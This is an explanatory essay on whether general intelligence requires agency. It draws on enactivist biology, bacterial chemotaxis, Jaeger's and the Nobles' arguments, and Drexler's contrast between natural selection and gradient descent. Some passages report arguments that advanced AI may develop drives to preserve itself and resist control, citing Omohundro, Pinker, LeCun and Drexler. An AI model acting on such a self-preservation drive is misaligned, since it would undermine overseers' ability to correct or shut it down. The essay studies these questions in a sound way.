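# Does general intelligence require agency?

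## The question and its terms

Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether anything can be generally intelligent without being an agent, that is, without choosing its actions for their consequences. Some hold that thinking at all requires being an autonomous agent with something at stake. Others reply that organisms needed agency to survive, but that a system could have broad cognitive ability without goals of its own, initiative or any drive to keep existing.

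Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) summarises the talks at a symposium on agency held in May 2026 by the Canadian research consortium IVADO. One speaker, the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran, argued that an agent must actively maintain itself and that some outcomes must matter to it. He thinks current AI does not meet these conditions, and suggested that it may be "intelligence without agency". The Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which announces a lecture by the Yale philosopher Luciano Floridi, describes AI as a new kind of agency that acts effectively and solves problems without any understanding or genuine reasoning. The two philosophers may agree on nearly every fact about current AI, but Barandiaran requires more for agency and less for intelligence than Floridi does.

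### Intelligence and agency

General intelligence here means competence across a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A program that only plays chess lacks it, however well it plays. This definition doesn't mention goals or action, and it is provisional because some formal definitions of intelligence do include goals.

Agency is the capacity to select actions because of their expected outcomes. A creature can do what brings it food without doing it because it expects food. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung distinguishes habitual control, in which a system has learned which actions tend to be rewarded, from goal-directed control, in which it works out what each action would lead to and how valuable that would be. Psychologists can tell the two apart by devaluing the outcome. They train an animal to press a lever for some food, make that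 food less appealing to it, and then check whether it still presses the lever, as an animal acting from habit will.

Dung treats this as a difference of degree along one dimension, goal-directedness, and adds four more dimensions: autonomy (setting oneself in motion and learning about the world), efficacy (affecting the world without going through someone else), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons that one can reflect on and endorse). A system's position on all five is its agency profile. Profiles need not form a single ranking. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack efficacy but score high on the other four dimensions.

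The minimum on Dung's scale is very low. A chess engine meets it, because an observer can predict its moves better by supposing that it is trying to capture the opponent's queen. A pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking out any particular state. By the same test, Dung credits a large language model with the goal of predicting text accurately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which favours restricting the agency of AI systems, disagrees about language models. It holds that a goal-directed system must prefer one outcome in its environment to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing, and that a model that has only learned the distribution of human text has no such preference.

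If predicting text well counts as pursuing a goal, then every capable language model is an agent, and the claim that intelligence requires agency becomes true but nearly trivial. Under the stricter definition above, assigning probabilities to the next word is not enough to make a model an agent, because it doesn't involve choosing the word for the effects of someone reading it.

Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), a University of Michigan working paper, also describes agency as a profile of capacities. It lists seven: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva, which swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, ranks low, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns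 a map of the room.

The list poses a problem for the present question. Representation, expectation and learning are much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, so anyone who counts them as agency will find some agency in every intelligent system by definition. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) avoids this by defining agency independently of intelligence, in terms of the rigidity of a system's preferences, its ability to operate without constant oversight, and its pursuit of a goal despite obstacles. Dung also denies that agency reduces to intelligence, giving the example of bacteria, which have minimal agency and seem to have no intelligence. But this example doesn't settle whether intelligence can exist without agency, which is the disputed question.

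### Goals, initiative, autonomy, persistence

Independent goals are those that a system has or forms itself, rather than ones that a user or designer sets for a task. The passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination, and the car chooses the lanes and turns. Chai and Railton think that most current AI agents are like the taxi, because people set the end and the system chooses only its sub-goals and plans. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI lacks genuine agency partly because it is confined to pre-programmed objectives. The philosopher Maarten Boudry suspects in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" covers two different things, the standing drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, context-bound targets of digital systems.

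"Independent" cannot mean "free of outside causes", though, or nobody would qualify. The philosopher Jeff Sebo made this point at the IVADO symposium when he warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, since biology and upbringing shape humans too. The workable distinction is between a goal that a system keeps across situations and a goal that somebody gives it for one situation.

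Initiative means starting to act without a request or prompt. Dung calls it minimal autonomy, and his example of a system without it is ChatGPT, which does nothing until someone types. Chai and Railton use "initiate" more loosely. In their sense, an assistant asked to buy a cinema ticket initiates actions when it looks up the film schedules without further instruction. This is better described as operational autonomy, because the assistant is still carrying out a request. Even a simple machine can have initiative in the strict sense, as a robot vacuum does when it sets off by itself from time to time to check for dust.

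"Autonomy" has two largely unrelated senses. Operational autonomy is the ability to carry out a task without step-by-step human control. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Inference* that it varies with the setting and the part of the job. A robot may manage alone on a factory floor but fail in a crowded street, or it may steer itself while people decide where it should go. Biological autonomy is the organisation of a system that produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does. A driverless taxi has a great deal of operational autonomy but no biological autonomy.

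Researchers sometimes substitute one of these terms for another. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study of how people assign causal responsibility, treats autonomy as being free from outside control and generating one's own goals, and then uses "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably. The study gives a sound reason for this, which is that autonomy is the only part of agency its scenarios vary. Anyone who used the terms this way in the present dispute would assume, without noticing, that an agent must have its own goals.

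Persistence, or continuing over time as one system, also has several meanings. A system may keep a stored state, such as a saved chess position. It may keep learning, so that what happened last week changes what it does today. Or it may have a drive to go on existing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a goal is an arbitrary choice of what to value, and that a system has to keep track of that choice to pursue it. This requires only stored state, which could be a line in a file. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the prospects of AI, accepts in *The Resource Frame* that lasting world models and cumulative skills will be valuable, but denies that they need a self with a drive to preserve itself.

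The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless their builders explicitly counteract the tendency. *Agency from a causal perspective* offers an apparent counterexample in GPS navigation, which is somewhat goal-directed but shows no self-preservation. This is weak evidence against Omohundro's claim, which concerns advanced systems, but it does show that a system can have a goal without a drive to survive.

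### A thermostat, a chess program and a person

Someone asks a chess program, and then a person, for the best move in a chess position. The thermostat keeping the room warm could not answer that question.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | No | No | Yes |
| Agency | Barely: it follows a fixed rule | Yes, within the game | Yes |
| Independent goals | No | No: its designer chose winning | Yes |
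| Initiative | In a thin sense: it starts when the room cools | No: it waits for a position | Yes |
| Operational autonomy | Yes | Yes, while it searches for a move | Yes |
| Biological autonomy | No | No | Yes |
| Stored state | The set temperature | The position | Memories |
| Continued learning | No | Usually not during play | Yes |
| Drive to go on existing | No | No | Ordinarily, yes |

A thermostat has more initiative than a chess program but less agency. A chess program and a person may both answer "knight takes pawn", and a reader couldn't tell from that answer that only the person has plans outside the game. While answering, the person is also working on someone else's goal at someone else's request, much as the program is.

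No column combines general intelligence with a lack of agency. The dispute is over whether that combination is possible, and there is no clear example of it in ordinary experience. Healthy adults have all the properties at once, so observing them can't show which properties are necessary for intelligence.

### Four readings of "requires"

On the definitional reading, agency is part of what the word "intelligence" means, just as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. No discovery about brains or machines could refute this, so people can only argue about whether the definition is a good one. Computer science has long associated intelligence with agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field's leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, had the phrase "intelligent agent" on its cover in 1995.

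The constitutive reading is a claim about the nature of intelligence, not the meaning of the word. It holds that nothing could think without being an agent, just as nothing could be water without containing hydrogen. A single clear case of a thinker without agency would refute it.

On the developmental reading, a system cannot acquire general intelligence without acting and encountering the consequences of its actions, though it might keep that intelligence after it stops acting. On the practical reading, general intelligence is possible without agency, but systems without agency will be less capable than systems that act, or will lose out to them.

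Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another. Proof that nobody becomes strong at chess without playing thousands of games would support a developmental claim about chess. It would not show that a grandmaster who glances at a stranger's board and remarks that White is winning is playing a game at that moment. Learning and judging are even easier to separate in programs. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and an engineer could copy the finished network onto a machine that has never played anything. The copy would judge positions as well as the original. If customers turned out to prefer a chess program that also enters tournaments and arranges travel, that would support a practical claim but leave open whether a program that does neither thinks.

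The constitutive reading is the strongest. If it holds, systems without agency will be less capable. Even then, a generally intelligent system need not learn by acting, since an engineer might conceivably build a finished agent directly.

Chai and Railton move between the readings. They call agency a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent, which is a developmental claim and suggests a practical one. They argue that in evolution the agency needed to sustain intelligence had to develop along with it, which is also a developmental claim, but about lineages rather than individuals. They also make a constitutive claim, that adjusting to feedback from its own actions is part of what justifies saying a system solves problems itself. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, whose play improved as its developers removed human input. This supports the developmental claim for board games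 with exact rules and a clear winner, but gives little support to the constitutive one. They also grant that systems that recognise images or predict protein structure take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. Both sides therefore accept that some cognitive competence is possible without agency, and they disagree about whether broad competence requires it.

Eight cases bear on the four readings:

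- The living cell tests the constitutive reading, through the claim that cognition and biological autonomy are one phenomenon.
- The comparison of natural selection with machine training tests the developmental reading at the scale of lineages.
- Learning by acting tests the developmental reading for individual animals, infants and models.
- Patients who lost initiative or memory test the constitutive reading one property at a time.
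- Formal definitions of intelligence test the definitional reading.
- An oracle, a system that answers questions and does nothing else, tests the constitutive reading at high levels of ability.
- A predictor whose designers gave it no goals tests the practical reading, since it would have to be useful enough to compete.
- Language models that run both as answerers and as agents test the practical reading on systems that already exist.

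### Three charges

Participants in this debate accuse one another of three errors with similar names. One is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that lacks them. At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi accused people who take the agent-like behaviour of language models as proof of agency of making this error. In her view, the models reproduce patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. She also questioned the assumption that greater intelligence would automatically bring agency.

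Anthropocentrism is using humans as the standard for every case. A person can do this even while carefully avoiding anthropomorphism, for instance by refusing to credit a machine with any belief that does not work exactly as human beliefs do. Dung warns against assuming that a machine's beliefs must work that way. The claim that intelligence requires agency may also be anthropocentric. Humans are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and they have goals, initiative and a strong wish to stay alive, but general intelligence may not require these traits.

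Biocentrism takes living things in general as the standard. Barandiaran's account of agency is open to the charge of biocentrism but not of anthropocentrism, since bacteria meet his conditions as well as humans do. Dung objects to biocentric definitions, arguing that an account of agency should leave open whether evolution or an engineer produced the system and whether it is made of cells or silicon. He allows that agency may turn out to depend on biology, but holds that this would have to be discovered empirically. The error is therefore to make agency depend on self-maintenance by definition alone, and someone who gives reasons for that dependence does not commit it.

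## The living cell: the claim that cognition and autonomy are one phenomenon

Some biologists and philosophers hold that a single cell, though it has no brain, does in a minimal way what a mind does, and that it does so by keeping itself alive. Their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. If they are right, a machine that does not maintain itself cannot think, however well it answers questions.

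### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by spinning several long filaments. While its motors all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a roughly straight run of about a second. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle breaks up and the cell tumbles on the spot, so the next run starts in a more or less random direction. The cell cannot steer and can only vary how long it runs before the next tumble.

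The cell can climb a sugar gradient just by changing how often it tumbles. Receptor proteins at its surface bind sugar molecules, and slower chemical changes to the receptors leave a trace of how much sugar they bound a few seconds earlier. When the receptors are binding more sugar than they were then, the cell tumbles less often. Runs towards more sugar therefore last longer than runs in other directions, and over many runs the cell drifts up the gradient.

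The sugar then feeds the cell's metabolism, the network of reactions that supplies it with energy and raw material. Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how the parts of a cell depend on one another. Metabolism makes proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only in the cell's tightly regulated interior. The interior stays regulated only because a membrane and its transport proteins control what goes in and out. Metabolism also makes the membrane and the transport proteins, so if the energy runs out, all of these processes stop.

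Sugar is good for a cell in the sense that the cell needs sugar, or some substitute, to survive. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that some chemicals are nutrients and others poisons because the cell produces itself. Nobody gave the cell this standard of good and bad, whereas a householder chose the temperature that a thermostat keeps.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this circular organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products keep the network running and mark it off from its surroundings. Matter and energy flow through it, but each process depends on others inside the network. A candle flame also draws in the air that keeps it burning, but Jaeger argues that an organism differs because it uses the energy flowing through it to build the structures,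 such as enzymes and membranes, that direct the flow.

Maturana and Varela went on to identify life with cognition, claiming that "living as a process is a process of cognition" (quoted in Sebastian Sander Oest, *Life–Mind Continuity*). They reasoned that a living system keeps itself whole by interacting with its environment, and that this interaction is already a form of knowing.

### Adaptivity and sense-making

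Autopoiesis alone does not explain why more sugar is better for a cell than less, because a cell is either producing itself or it isn't. Suppose a cell repairs itself as long as sugar happens to drift in, and dies when the sugar stops. Its self-production is intact until it dies, so nothing in its organisation distinguishes a thin supply from a rich one.

Ezequiel Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005) filled this gap by adding adaptivity. An adaptive organism regulates itself: when its state drifts towards the limits of what it can survive, it changes course before reaching them. The bacterium, for example, climbs the gradient while it still has sugar to live on. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2011) agrees that self-production alone is not enough, and thinks nothing is recognisably living without adaptivity.

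Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the metabolism it serves. In *E. coli* this decoupling is extensive. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that these bacteria swim towards some sugar-like chemicals that they cannot use, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim towards it. The receptors respond to the molecule whether or not the cell benefits from it. *E. coli* has other receptors that track its own energy supply, and these fit Di Paolo's description better. But for much of what the cell does, the benefit of sugar explains why ancestors with sugar receptors survived, without affecting how the cell steers now.

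Enactivists understand cognition as something an organism does in dealing with the world, not as building an inner picture of it. They call the bacterium's relation to sugar "sense-making". Sucrose is the same molecule everywhere, but it is food only for an organism that can live on it. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami similarly hold, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, that a bacterium encounters glucose as something worth pursuing, and that the chemistry of glucose alone does not explain this.

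Thompson's broader claim is the life–mind continuity thesis. In *Could all life be sentient*, he says that explaining mental phenomena takes the same concepts as explaining life: individuality, agency, sense-making and value. He treats whether living things feel as a separate question. Responding to a stimulus does not by itself show that a cell feels anything, so someone could accept sense-making in bacteria and still doubt that they have any experience.

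### The identity argument

The reasoning that leads from the cell to a limit on machines runs as follows:

1. Cognition requires that things matter to the system. A system to which nothing is better or worse merely undergoes events.
2. Things matter only to a system that must maintain itself, because only such a system has something to lose.
3. Therefore only self-maintaining, autonomous systems have cognition.

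The conclusion follows from the premises, but to show that cognition and autonomy are one phenomenon, an enactivist must also show the converse, that every system that maintains itself adaptively has cognition. The converse would settle whether bacteria think, but it doesn't affect whether a machine with nothing at stake could think, which depends only on the two premises.

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of agency that connects it with autonomy. An agent must produce or sustain itself as a distinct individual, its norms must arise from that process, and it must be the source of its own exchanges with the environment. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate the last condition with a hospital patient. A nurse's care serves the patient's needs, but the patient is not the source of that care.

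Biological autonomy is different from the capacity to select actions because of their expected outcomes. A bacterium is fully autonomous in the biological sense, but it doesn't swim straight for longer because it expects sugar. Jaeger says that even the simplest organism has predictive models, but he uses the term broadly enough to include any evolved mechanism that works in relation to future outcomes. If the identity argument succeeds, it shows that thinkers must sustain themselves, but not that they must also choose among expected outcomes.

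### Mattering and motivation

The bacterium gives a reason to doubt that cognition requires things to matter. Its receptors and their chemical trace register whether sugar is rising, and a chain of proteins from the receptors to the motors makes the cell tumble less when it is. If an engineer reversed the effect of that chain, the cell would register rising sugar as before but swim away from it. Registering the gradient seems to be the cognitive part of this behavior. The fact that sugar is good for the cell is relevant only to the approach, which looks like motivation.

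People show the same separation. An accountant who is indifferent to a client's business can still find the error in its books. An enactivist may reply that she cares about something, such as her fee or her reputation, and that a person who cared about nothing would not open the books. That is probably true, but caring explains why she does the work, not how she understands the figures.

A better enactivist reply is that cognition can go wrong, and nothing can go wrong without a standard. For the bacterium, the standard is its own survival. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model has no such standard of its own, because the measure of error that shaped it in training came from outside. As evidence, they point out that models often identify their errors when asked but don't notice them unprompted. This evidence has weakened, since models trained to reason at length now often correct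 themselves partway through an answer. Their point about the source of the standard remains, but a standard from outside can still be a good one. An answer that puts Paris in Italy is wrong even if whoever gives it has nothing at stake.

Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines* (2025), challenge enactivists to say what does the evaluating inside a cell. If the cell evaluates a change in its surroundings by changing its own structure, then something must evaluate that structural change too, and so on without end. If a blind mechanism can do the evaluating, it is unclear what talk of meaning adds. An enactivist can stop the regress by saying that the regulation is the evaluation, so nothing else has to evaluate it. But if a mechanism is enough, the enactivist still has to explain why it must belong to something alive.

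### What self-maintenance adds

Human beings pose an obvious problem for the second premise, that things matter only to a system that must maintain itself. People care about many things that don't help them survive, and sometimes die for them. Jaeger notes that organisms which sacrifice themselves usually benefit their offspring or relatives. That may explain how such behaviour evolved, but it doesn't show that what matters to a hunger striker is her relatives' genes.

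Barandiaran and Almendros have a more promising answer. They argue that a person is not only a self-maintaining body but also a network of habits that sustain one another through use, and that this network sets its own norms. For example, someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher wants to write a good paper, and writing it sustains that identity. On this account, what matters to a person may have little to do with metabolism.

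This answer makes the premise more plausible but loosens its connection with life. Varela treated autopoiesis as the biochemical case of a more general autonomy. Barbara Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that an autonomous agent need not be biologically alive. She believes that groups of people, and people combined with the devices they think with, can meet the conditions set by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. She concedes that these do so thanks to their living members, but she expects that a wholly artificial autonomous system, if anyone builds one, would function just like an organism without being alive.

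Existing programs would still fail the premise, because they have nothing to lose. Jaeger observes that an algorithm spends no energy on persisting, and that someone can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. Suppose a company runs two copies of one language model. The first must earn the money for its own computing and shuts down permanently if the money runs out. A sponsor pays for the second indefinitely. Whether anything matters to the first copy is debatable, and Jaeger would say nothing does, since it does not manufacture its own parts. But both copies have the same weights and would give the same answer to a question about contract law or protein chemistry, so they are equally competent even if only the first has something at stake.

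The premise may therefore be true as a claim about caring. It is reasonable to think that nothing can be good or bad for a system with no condition of its own to preserve. That would affect whether a machine can have interests, but it would limit the machine's intelligence only if cognition required that things matter to the machine.

### From all known thinkers to all possible ones

Every undisputed thinker so far has been alive, which gives the identity argument some of its appeal but is weak evidence about what is possible. Until the seventeenth century, everything that could add two numbers was also alive. Then Wilhelm Schickard and Blaise Pascal built machines that used gears to add and carry tens. Before that, only organisms could add because nobody had worked out how to make anything else that could.

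Enactivists need not rely on this induction, because they claim to have found what life and mind have in common. Oest's paper helps to show how much this would prove by discussing two versions of continuity that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguished in 1994. According to weak continuity, anything that has a mind is alive, though not everything alive has a mind. According to strong continuity, life and mind share an abstract pattern of organisation, and the functions of mind are enriched versions of functions found in all life.

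Strong continuity does not include weak continuity, although the labels suggest it does. Oest argues that we should treat the question of which things have life and mind separately from the question of which properties make something living or minded. An abstract pattern may occur in more than one kind of thing, so even if life and mind share their organisation as Thompson believes, a computer could have enough of that organisation to think without having whatever else life requires. To rule this out, an enactivist has to show that something in the pattern cannot exist outside an organism.

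### Jaeger on why algorithms only mimic

Jaeger tries to show this. He concludes that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely within the present approach to AI, and expects that if anyone ever creates it, it will come out of a biological laboratory. He claims only that general intelligence requires agency, and does not accept that life and cognition are the same thing. In his view a single cell is an agent, since it pursues its own goal of staying alive, but it has no cognition.

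Part of his case rests on his definition of general intelligence, which includes reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, coping with ambiguity, forming new representations, and autonomously setting and adjusting one's own goals. A system that has only the goals others give it does not meet this definition. He argues that algorithms always act on behalf of someone, even when large datasets and broad training objectives make it hard to see that the goal came from people. Someone who uses "general intelligence" to mean only broad competence can agree with all of this and still think that an algorithm might have it.

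Jaeger also argues from embodiment. Engineers keep a computer's software as separate from its hardware as they can, so that one program will run on many machines. In a cell, the enzymes that read the genes are themselves products of the genes, and they work only after folding inside a living cell. Jaeger infers that an organism is in direct contact with its surroundings, while an algorithm reaches the world only through interfaces that somebody else designed. This difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should limit intelligence. A cochlear implant also turns sound into electrical signals by rules that engineers wrote, and its user can understand speech.

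Jaeger's most substantial argument is about relevance. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between a small world, in which every problem has a definite starting point, goal and set of possible steps, and a large world, in which most problems are ill-defined. Organisms live in a large world, and they must pick out what is relevant before they can solve a problem. He argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because it would have to limit its search for what is relevant, and that requires having already determined what is relevant. He also holds that an algorithm never faces this difficulty, because its world consists only of its code and data.

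Yet by Jaeger's own account, the bacterium sorts nutrients from toxins using a mechanism that natural selection produced. The regress stops because the cell doesn't search for what is relevant. A mechanism produced by training might stop the regress in the same way, and nothing in the relevance argument rules this out. Jaeger would answer that nothing is relevant *to* an algorithm, because it is not alive and so cannot want anything. But this answer relies on the claim about mattering.

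The relevance argument also leads to predictions that have not held up well. Jaeger says that algorithms cannot handle ambiguity or common sense, and that a purely formal system contains no double meanings. Barandiaran and Almendros, who are at least as skeptical of machine agency, report that language models explain jokes, with some notable limitations, and take context into account when translating. They add that researchers have retired the Winograd schemas, a well-known test of common sense in which the reader has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

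They also mention tasks that people can solve without expertise but that were hard for models. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players get no instructions and must work out the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of about 0.5 per cent for the best model in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A puzzle game is still a small world, as Jaeger could say, but discovering an unstated aim is much closer to his ill-defined problems than chess is, and in 2023 he described these difficulties as largely intractable.

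### The library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions of the 2009 definition to language models. A model does not produce or sustain itself, since people and their equipment keep it running. It doesn't generate its own norms, because it is not at risk of falling apart if it fails. They think models partly meet only the condition that an agent be the source of its own exchanges with its environment. A model by itself only responds to a prompt, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. With added memory, tools and planning, it can direct much of its own further activity.

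They propose the term "interlocutor automaton" in place of "agent". An automaton, in their usage, carries out operations without human intervention but cannot define its own identity or norms. This one can converse, and it gives people access to an enormous body of human writing, so they also call it a library that talks. Its output has the structure of purposeful activity because it learned from texts written by people with purposes. They use "task" for something, such as calculating or writing, that a machine can carry out as an operation and a person can perform as an action.

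This paper adds "(collective)" to Barandiaran's phrase "intelligence without agency", which reverses Floridi's description of language models. Granting models any intelligence is a notable concession from enactivists, though "collective" qualifies it. In their view, the intelligence comes from the people who wrote the texts, and the model makes it available.

How much the qualification matters depends on how well a model can handle questions that nobody has answered. A search engine that returns a proof has only found a mathematician's work. A model that proves something new has learned from mathematicians, but so has every mathematics student, and nobody credits a student's proof to her teachers' intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the view that models merely recombine words. They leave open the practical version of the claim that intelligence requires agency, which is that a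 system without genuine agency can't reliably complete long tasks with many steps.

### Discovery or stipulation

If it is a discovery that cognition and autonomy are one phenomenon, people must be able to recognise cognition before they know whether it depends on self-maintenance, just as they could recognise water before chemists found hydrogen in it. The usual signs of cognition are reasoning, learning and solving problems. Language models show at least some of these, so they appear to be counterexamples. An enactivist who excludes them because they do not maintain themselves turns the thesis into a rule about how to use the word "cognition".

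An enactivist could reasonably reply that superficial signs can mislead. Fool's gold looks like gold, and a chemist who says it isn't gold is not laying down a definition. But fool's gold also behaves differently from gold. For example, it is less dense and shatters under a hammer. For the comparison to work, an enactivist has to say what a thinker can do that a mimic cannot. Jaeger rightly gave examples of such abilities, but models have been acquiring them.

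The disagreements among people who start from the cell also suggest that the issue is partly verbal. Oest reports that Thompson took sense-making to be enough for cognition in his 2007 book, whereas Tom Froese and Di Paolo held that cognition requires a nervous system. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues describe two further camps. Radical enactivists such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that simple organisms direct their behaviour at things in the world, but that these things have no meaning for them. Mario Villalobos and others who want to return to Maturana and Varela's original theory deny even that the behaviour is directed at anything. They regard a bacterium's apparent purpose as an illusion of the human observer, like the impression that the sun goes round the earth. Di Paolo and Thompson (2014) acknowledge that enactivists have extended the original theory, and perhaps departed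 from it.

All these writers could accept the same account of receptors, filaments and metabolism and still disagree about whether the cell has cognition, meaning or purposes. More biochemistry would not obviously settle the matter. Fred Keijzer, whom Oest sets against Thompson, responds by treating cognition as a working concept that researchers should revise as they study living things. That is a sensible way to organise a science of organisms, but it doesn't show that only organisms can think.

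Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues, like many enactivists, reserve the word "cognition" for living things, but they call it "excessively arbitrary" to attribute intelligence only to living things. They think some intelligent behaviour comes from regular physical mechanisms that existed before life, and they point to robots that reproduce simple animal behaviour. So a biologist can reserve "cognition" for organisms without drawing any conclusion about how capable a machine could become.

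### Agency for organisms, intelligence for machines

The biologists Denis and Raymond Noble are as strict as Jaeger about agency but reach the opposite conclusion about intelligence. In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (2025), they say that intelligence can be fully artificial, but they reserve agency, and with it responsibility, for organisms. On their account, an agent must be causally independent, intentional and creative, and above all it must use chance. Organisms do this at every level, including the channels in cell membranes, the immune system, which generates random variants of its antibodies, and the brain. To make an artificial agent, engineers would have to reproduce this constrained use of chance at all those levels. In the same journal issue, Soto and Sonnenschein's *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) takes a similar view of existing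 machines, tracing their apparent agency to the people who made them.

The Nobles compare choice in living things to poker, which involves intuition and unpredictability, rather than to chess. The comparison doesn't help their case, because in 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker, partly by randomising its play. This doesn't affect their claim about chance at many biological levels, but organisms are evidently not alone in being able to use chance skilfully to make decisions.

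Their willingness to call machines intelligent gives only limited support to the idea of intelligence without agency, because their examples of artificial intelligence are books, databases and algorithms, and a book does not solve problems its author never considered. Their paper does show that a demanding biological account of agency is compatible with crediting machines with intelligence. Jaeger reaches the opposite conclusion because he includes goal-setting in the definition of general intelligence.

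### A definition copied from life

A bacterium meets Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's conditions for agency without language, deliberation or a brain, so critics could object that the definition is biased toward living things, but not that it is biased toward humans.

The charge does not apply to Thompson and Di Paolo, because they argue for the tie between cognition and life, even if their argument falls short. It is fairer against anyone who uses "cognition" to mean an activity of living things and then presents its absence in machines as a finding.

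The charge of anthropocentrism partly applies to Jaeger's definition of general intelligence, but not to his biology. His concept of agency comes from the cell. However, he says that his concept of general intelligence is meant to capture the everyday meaning of the term, and people acquired that meaning by talking about one another. Setting one's own goals may be on his list because all the generally intelligent beings that people know do it.

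## Organisms and trained models: is agency a product of natural selection?

Every animal that solves problems also looks for food, avoids injury and tries to stay alive. This may be because intelligence needs goals. Or natural selection may have put the two together, in which case engineers who build intelligence by another method could leave the goals out.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued for the second view in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In an extract published in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, he compared the fear of power-hungry robots to a fear that jet planes will swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. In September 2019, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than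 horns do, and that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

Eric Drexler made the most detailed version of the argument in a November 2025 essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which he revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* in January 2026. He thinks people expect intelligent machines to pursue their own goals, preserve themselves and resist control because every intelligence they have met was an evolved creature.

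### Selection and gradient descent

Drexler starts from the principle that the way a process selects determines what it produces. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before breeding passes on no genes, so every living animal comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Drexler concludes that animals have their cognitive abilities because those abilities supported behaviour that served survival and reproduction, though he allows that some traits are genetic by-products.

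Training a language model works differently. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It reads a passage and assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, and the training program computes an error, or loss, of −ln *p*. If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and at 0.2 it would be about 1.6. The program then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves them all slightly in the direction that reduces it:

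θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent. L does not depend on whether anyone will run the model tomorrow. Developers also choose between network designs, datasets and training methods, but Drexler says they choose by how well the resulting system does its tasks.

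He points out two further differences. A failed organism contributes nothing to later generations, whereas the training program uses a bad prediction to improve the parameters. Successful ideas also pass freely between AI developers, while bats will never inherit birds' wings. These differences help to explain why AI develops quickly, but they have little bearing on whether it has drives. A fast process that rewarded survival would presumably still produce systems with a drive to survive. Drexler's argument depends on training rewarding something other than survival.

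An optimisation process can produce traits that are not part of its objective. Natural selection favours leaving descendants, yet people compose symphonies and use contraception. So the training objective is a reason to expect that a model will lack a survival drive, but it doesn't rule one out.

### What organisms need

Drexler lists five things that organisms must have and AI systems can lack:

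- **Reproduction.** A species lasts only if its members breed, but engineers can build and copy an AI system.
- **Self-modification.** An animal has to grow, heal and learn, whereas developers can update a model from outside.
- **Continuity.** Death ends an animal's contribution to evolution. A company can start a model when a question arrives and stop it after the answer.
- **Action in the world.** An animal that does nothing starves. A model can sit on a disk indefinitely, and it can respond without ever initiating anything.
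- **Goal-directedness as an organising principle.** All of an animal's capacities serve its fitness. A model has learned many patterns, some of them goal-directed, that need not serve any single goal.

Continuity is the item people are most likely to dispute, because a useful assistant has to remember things. Drexler answers with what he calls fleet learning. Suppose a hundred delivery robots share what they learn. If one skids on wet leaves, all of them slow down for leaves the next morning. The knowledge lasts even if the owner scraps that robot, so no individual robot needs to last or care about lasting.

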